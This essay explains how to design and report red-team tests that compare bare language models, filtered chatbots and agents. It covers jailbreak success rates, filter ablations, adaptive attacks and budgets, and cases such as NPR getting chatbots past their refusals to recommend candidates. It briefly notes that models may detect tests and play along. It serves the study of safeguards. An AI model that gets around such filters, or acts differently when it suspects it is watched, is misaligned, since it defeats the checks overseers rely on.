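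Whether an agent ends up safer than its chat model depends on how much harm the scaffolding makes the model attempt and how much of that harm it then stops. Suppose the chat model does harm in a share c of cases, the agent attempts it in a share a, and permissions and approvals stop a share b of the attempts. The agent does harm in a(1 − b) of cases, which is less than c only if

b > 1 − c/a

With GPT-4o's figures from 2024, c is 12% and a is 74%, so the safeguards would have to stop more than 84% of attempts for the agent to be safer than the chat model. This comparison favours the agent because it treats a harmful action as no worse than a harmful answer. If the scaffolding makes the model more cautious, so that a is below c, the agent is safer even without safeguards, and any safeguard adds to that.

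For prompt injection, c is zero, so a safeguard that sometimes misses cannot bring the agent down to the chat model's level. Only removing the untrusted input or the agent's power to act would do that. For example, an agent that reads emails from strangers but cannot send, spend or delete anything cannot forward the user's mailbox, though it may still give the user a false summary.

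## How to test parts and wholes so that the results can be compared

GPT-4o attempted 74 of 100 harmful tasks as a browser agent and 12 as a chatbot, but the two sets of requests were worded slightly differently, so we can't tell exactly how much of the gap came from the browser. Many comparisons between a part and the whole have this kind of flaw. A sound ablation changes only the system's layers, so the requests, the judge that decides whether an answer is harmful, and the attacker's budget all stay the same. The testers then attack each version again with new attacks designed for it.

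### Four versions of one chatbot

In this invented example, a company's chatbot consists of a language model and two filters, A and B, which can only block answers. Testers collect 1,000 jailbreak prompts and run all of them on each of four configurations.

| Configuration | Harmful answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 600 | 60% |
| Model with filter A | 120 | 12% |
| Model with filter B | 120 | 12% |
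| Model with both filters | 110 | 11% |

Each filter alone stops 80% of the model's failures. If the filters missed attacks independently, B would also stop 80% of the 120 harmful answers that get past A, leaving 24, or 2.4%. In the test, B stops only ten of them, because the filters catch mostly the same attacks. Of the 600 failures, both filters catch 470, each catches ten that the other misses, and 110 get past both. The correlation between their misses is about 0.9, twice what Yang measured between two AI judges.

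Testers who ran only some of these configurations could draw a badly wrong conclusion. If they removed each filter separately from the full system, the rate would rise from 11% to 12% each time. They might decide that neither filter matters and switch both off, which would raise the rate to 60%. If they started from the bare model and added the filters in turn, they would credit the first with stopping 480 harmful answers and the second with ten. Filter B stops 480 harmful answers without A and ten with it, so a report that gives only one of those numbers is misleading.

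With n layers there are 2^n configurations, which is eight for three layers but 1,024 for ten. When there are too many to test, testers can run the bare model, the full system, each layer alone, and the full system with each layer removed. For ten layers this takes 22 configurations. They can then test pairs of layers that they suspect overlap.

Because these filters only block answers, the testers can save the model's 1,000 answers once and run both filters on the saved text. They can then see exactly which ten answers B caught. If they generated new answers for each of the four configurations instead, chance alone could move the difference between 12% and 11% by nearly three percentage points in either direction.

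Saved answers can't be used to test a layer that rewrites the prompt, because the model would have answered the new prompt differently. They are also poor evidence of how agents behave, because an agent whose command fails may try another way to reach the same goal. Testers won't see this if they set the safeguards to observe without blocking, as OpenAI did in its test of planted targets.

### The judge and the budget

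Studies define a successful attack differently. Some count any answer that isn't an explicit refusal, while others count only answers that fulfil the harmful purpose. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built by MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. The researchers could not always reproduce the success rates that an attack's inventors had published, partly because of these different definitions.

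They also found that language models acting as judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. Using the same judge for every configuration does not cancel this error. Suppose the two invented filters were independent, with true rates of 60% with neither filter, 12% with either one alone and 2.4% with both, but the judge wrongly marked 5% of safe outcomes as harmful. The measured rates would be about 62%, 16%, 16% and 7%. Given the first three figures, independent filters should produce a rate of about 4% together, so the testers would wrongly conclude that the filters overlap. False alarms distort the measured rate most in the safest configuration, so a person should check the largest share of the judge's decisions there.

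Testers also need to run harmless requests through every configuration because, as Maple and colleagues put it, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe." A filter that halves the attack success rate by refusing half of all requests adds very little.

Testing a layer at only one attacker budget can make it look better or worse than it is. Suppose each try at a request succeeds 1% of the time against one version of a system and 0.1% of the time against a version with an extra layer, and that tries are independent. With ten tries per request, the attacker succeeds on about 10% of requests against the first version and 1% against the second, so the layer seems to prevent nine-tenths of the harm. With 1,000 tries, the figures rise to almost 100% and about 63%, and the same layer prevents little more than a third. Testers should report success at several budgets. They should also say what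 the budget limits, because an account ban restricts an attacker's queries but not their computing power or working hours.

### New attacks for each version

The table of four configurations shows what the filters do to one fixed list of prompts. To find out how hard each configuration is to break, the testers have to attack each one separately, with the same budget, and then try every resulting attack on every configuration. In the invented example, the results might look like this.

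| Attack developed against | Model alone | With A | With B | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Model with A | 70% | 45% | 6% | 5% |
| Model with B | 65% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Model with both | 50% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

The highest figure in each column is the best available estimate of that version's worst-case failure rate. The two filters did equally well against the fixed list, but a new attack gets past A 45% of the time and past B only 20% of the time. Testing the full chatbot with only the attack that works best on the bare model would have given a failure rate of 4%, when the true worst case is at least 18%.

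Trying every attack on every version also reveals careless testing. When the added layers only block, an attack must work at least as often on the model alone as on the full system. If the attack in the bottom row had succeeded 95% of the time on the model alone, it would have beaten the attack developed for the model alone, showing that the testers had stopped searching too soon.

Equal effort is hard to achieve. Maple and colleagues chose their attack settings by trying them on three models, including Qwen2.5-7B, which was also among the eight models they scored. One of the attacks also used Qwen to write its prompts. The team noticed this after running the tests and kept both the model and the attack. That attack accounted for about one-eleventh of the attempts, so if Qwen failed in a share R of all attempts, leaving the attack out could lower R by at most (1 − R)/10. If R were 40%, that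 would be at most six percentage points. This limit does not cover the other attacks, whose settings the team also tuned partly on Qwen.

### When the remaining parts were built around the missing one

Testers who run an ablation assume that the remaining parts will behave normally without the missing one, but those parts often don't, because engineers adjusted them with the missing one in place. The first stage of Anthropic's two-stage classifier flags about 5.5% of conversations, which is tolerable only because a second stage checks them. If testers removed the second stage and let the first refuse whatever it flagged, the first stage would look far too strict, but engineers wouldn't have chosen its threshold for a filter working alone.

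Training can cause the same problem. During the argument about KataGo, a commenter suggested that the network had never learned to refute the passing trick because search always refuted it first. Similarly, a company with a good output filter might train its model to refuse less, to annoy fewer customers. That model would do poorly if tested without the filter, but this wouldn't show that the company is bad at refusal training.

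There are two sensible ways to remove a layer, and they test different things. Testers can leave everything else unchanged, which shows what would happen if the layer crashed or if a thief took the model without it. Or they can let the engineers readjust the rest of the system, which shows whether the layer is worth having.

The answers can conflict. Suppose each filter in the invented chatbot wrongly blocks 0.5% of innocent conversations, with little overlap, so that together they block about 1%. Removing A raises the attack success rate on the fixed list from 11% to 12%, which seems to be a reason to keep it. But without A, the company could make B stricter until B alone blocked 1% of innocent conversations. If the stricter B let through 8% of the jailbreak prompts, the chatbot would be safer with B alone than with both filters, and customers would see no more false alarms than before.

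Readjusting a filter takes an afternoon, but retraining a model can take months, so testers usually report only the first kind of ablation. They should then limit their conclusion to the system as its makers built it.

### The dispute over what to test

Researchers disagree about whether a model on its own is the right thing to test. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that for most kinds of misuse it is not. Their best example is phishing. An email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to open an attachment looks like any ordinary email. If it is a phishing email, the malicious part is in the attachment, which the language model never receives. A company therefore could not stop a model from writing phishing emails without also stopping it from writing ordinary ones.

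The attacker doesn't need a jailbreak, because the harm can occur even when the model and every filter that reads only the text work as intended. For harms like this, a perfect score on a jailbreak test is almost no evidence about the danger. Even a test of the whole chatbot would miss what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the most effective protections, which are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They make a similar point about disinformation, since someone can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

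Narayanan and Kapoor want red teams to find out what attackers can do with AI that they couldn't do before, such as automating a cyberattack from the first email to the theft of data, so that others have time to prepare defences. They conclude that red teams should stop asking whether people can misuse a model, since the answer is always yes. They would have outsiders look for these new capabilities, because a developer that discovers a danger it cannot fix has to admit that it is releasing the model anyway.

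Narayanan and Kapoor confine the claim mainly to misuse and allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model can refuse without context. They originally listed sexual images made without consent as another exception in the essay, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person pictured has consented.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that the essay was right on many points and wrong on others. O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, that choosing between them takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

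Open models are the best evidence that safety can be a property of the model, because once a developer publishes the weights, the only protection it still provides is what the model cannot or will not do. Of these, only a lack of ability survives in every product built on the model, provided the product adds no new abilities. OpenAI relied on this when it fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible before publishing it, a test that would make no sense if safety were never a property of the model.

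The disagreement is ultimately about how many serious harms a model can recognise from the text in front of it. Phishing is extremely hard to recognise this way. Step-by-step help with assembling a dangerous virus is much easier to recognise, although Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most questions a bioterrorist would ask are about ordinary biology. They accept that misuse is easier to detect by reviewing an account's full history than by judging queries one at a time. That is a reason to test account monitoring, which most jailbreak studies leave out.

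In their red-teaming roadmap, Wang and colleagues make the strongest argument for testing whole systems, which is that attackers face the assembled product, with its interface, document search and plug-ins. They cite a survey of more than 200 safety evaluations, which found that most tests concentrate on the model and leave whole categories of risk unmeasured. What counts as a failure also depends on the product. A violent scene may be fine in a tool for novelists and unacceptable in a mathematics tutor for children, even if both run on the same model.

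But the roadmap still recommends testing safeguards separately as well as together, which would expose an overlap like the one between the invented filters. It therefore supports ablation more than it supports testing only the finished product.

Wang and colleagues also ask researchers to report the *delta*, the difference between the test and the real threat. Red teamers and criminals differ in skill, resources and motivation, and an imitation website is simpler than the internet. The model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. For example, a model that receives melodramatic threats to its family may infer that it is in an exercise and play along. Testing the whole system does not remove these differences.

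The decision that depends on a test usually determines whether to test a part or the whole system. A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know what the model can do without safeguards. A company deciding whether to let new customers send more messages per day needs to test the product with its account controls on. Neither test will help an email provider much in predicting whether phishing will get worse.

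### What benchmarks and rules test

The MLCommons benchmark can be run on either a bare model or a product, because it only needs to submit prompts and read replies. Maple and colleagues expect systems with added safeguards to do better than bare models, and better still when the model inside is more resistant. The first release could not test either prediction because it covers only eight openly published models. It leaves out closed models partly because their providers might keep the secret test prompts and partly because the providers' terms of service may forbid attacks.

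The design is a good example of a controlled comparison. The team sent 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, to every model, both plainly and rewritten as jailbreaks, and the same judge scored both sets of answers. Their main measure, the *Resilience Gap*, is the share of safe answers to the plain requests minus the share of safe answers under attack. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap was about 21 points for the three smaller models, which implies the five larger ones averaged roughly zero.

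Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain requests. They may have been robust, or they may have misunderstood the rewritten requests or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. The gap between the two failure rates can also be small because a model is unsafe to begin with. A model that fails on 30% of requests with or without a jailbreak has a gap of zero, but it is much less safe than one whose failure rate rises from 1% to 10%, a gap of nine points. To compare a model with a product built on it, readers need both failure rates, not only the gap.

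If MLCommons runs this version of the benchmark on commercial products, account bans and monitoring of long conversations cannot improve a product's score, because each attempt is a single prompt with no history. The team also picked the attack settings that worked best on three models without added filters, so products with filters will probably look safer than they would against attacks designed for them.

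*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the British government's AI Security Institute, lets developers test their safeguards through attacks on all of them combined or on individual components. It sets out five steps: developers state what their safeguards must achieve, including which attackers they have in mind and any assumptions; list the safeguards they plan to use; gather evidence that these work; plan regular reassessments; and decide whether all this is enough. The institute wants third parties to gather or assess the evidence.

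A requirement that the safeguards stop users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model concerns the whole system, so a developer with evidence only about components has to explain how that evidence supports a conclusion about the whole. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces an example of a *safety case*, a structured argument that connects such evidence to a conclusion about risk. The institute's list of safeguards includes measures that block harmful answers, measures that keep attackers from getting access, and measures that keep the other safeguards effective over time. An ablation that covers only the filters would leave the other two groups untested.

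The European Union's AI Act distinguishes models from systems, and a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must meet separate requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These two sets of duties often fall on different companies. Model providers must give technical documentation to the companies that build on their models, but a jailbreak rate in that documentation is of little use to those companies unless the documentation also states whether the provider's own filters were on during the test.

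### Claude through two interfaces

A dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026 shows how easily testers and companies can end up discussing different versions of the same product. A nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, had seven chatbots answer questions that voters commonly type into Google. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) reported that, in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. One in three answers from Claude was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT.

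McQue covered the findings for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic responded that the researchers had done part of their work through its API, the interface for programmers, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had found Claude's answers through the API and the web comparable in a separate internal test.

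Both statements could be true. The API may lack a safeguard that blocks harmful requests, but this may not affect whether Claude gives the correct registration deadline for Michigan. Other differences between the versions could matter more, such as whether Claude searches the web before answering. Anthropic also said that it had recently changed Claude's default instructions on its website to improve responses to people who ask for voting advice. These instructions do not automatically apply to programmers who use the API, so a change like this can make the two versions differ. The web version can also change from one month to the next.

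A finding that two versions are "comparable" is more reassuring when it rests on more answers. If each version were wrong about a third of the time, 50 answers from each would measure the difference between them only to within about plus or minus 18 percentage points. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 33% and 23%, the testers would need about 310 answers from each version. They would also need to ask both versions the same questions on the same days.

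Even if the web version had been much more accurate, the API results would still have described something people use. Other companies build products on the API, and their customers get whatever safeguards those companies add. But it would be a mistake to publish the API figure as the error rate of the chatbot on Anthropic's website without comparing the two.

In NPR's own test, reporters asked five chatbots whom to vote for, and all five declined at first. After two or three prompts, including a claim to be in a hurry, all but Google's Gemini supplied lists of candidates that matched the preferences of an imaginary voter. OpenAI objected that the test did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September had asked for advice on who or what to vote for. Bot Mutiny also notes that it is unclear how often real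 voters see such lists. These are good replies to the claim that chatbots often tell people how to vote, but they do not answer the finding that the chatbots' refusals are easy to get around.

### What to report

Most of these disputes would be shorter if every report on an attack included the same five pieces of information. The table shows how the testers of the invented chatbot might report them.

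| Item | Entry for the invented test |
|---|---|
| Configuration | The model version on sale from 1 to 5 June, through the web interface, with its normal hidden instructions and filter thresholds |
| Access | Attackers saw the final reply but not which filter had blocked it |
| Budget | 100 tries per request, 40 hours of work and $500 for each configuration |
| Layers removed | Filters A and B, separately and together, with nothing readjusted; account bans off throughout |
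| Claim | Against the 1,000 fixed prompts, adding filter B to filter A lowers the success rate by one percentage point |

The description of the configuration needs dates because companies change their products without changing the name. MLCommons lost two of the ten models it had selected for its benchmark because the service hosting them changed what it offered. The description of access has to cover what attackers could learn from a failed attempt as well as what they could send, since an attacker who knows which layer blocked a prompt can attack one layer at a time.

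Testers are more likely to get the list of removed layers wrong than any other item, because they may not think to include a layer they never encountered. Common examples are account bans, when the company has exempted the testers' account; the website's system prompt, when they test through an API without it; and human review, when the reviewers have agreed to ignore the red team.

A claim should be no broader than the tested configuration and budget allow, though one experiment may support several kinds of claim. The fixed prompts show that filter B adds little to filter A against known jailbreaks. The attack designed for both filters shows that someone with 40 hours and $500 can get harmful answers to about 18% of requests when account bans are turned off. To learn how well the attack would work for an ordinary customer, the testers would have to turn the bans back on and run it again.
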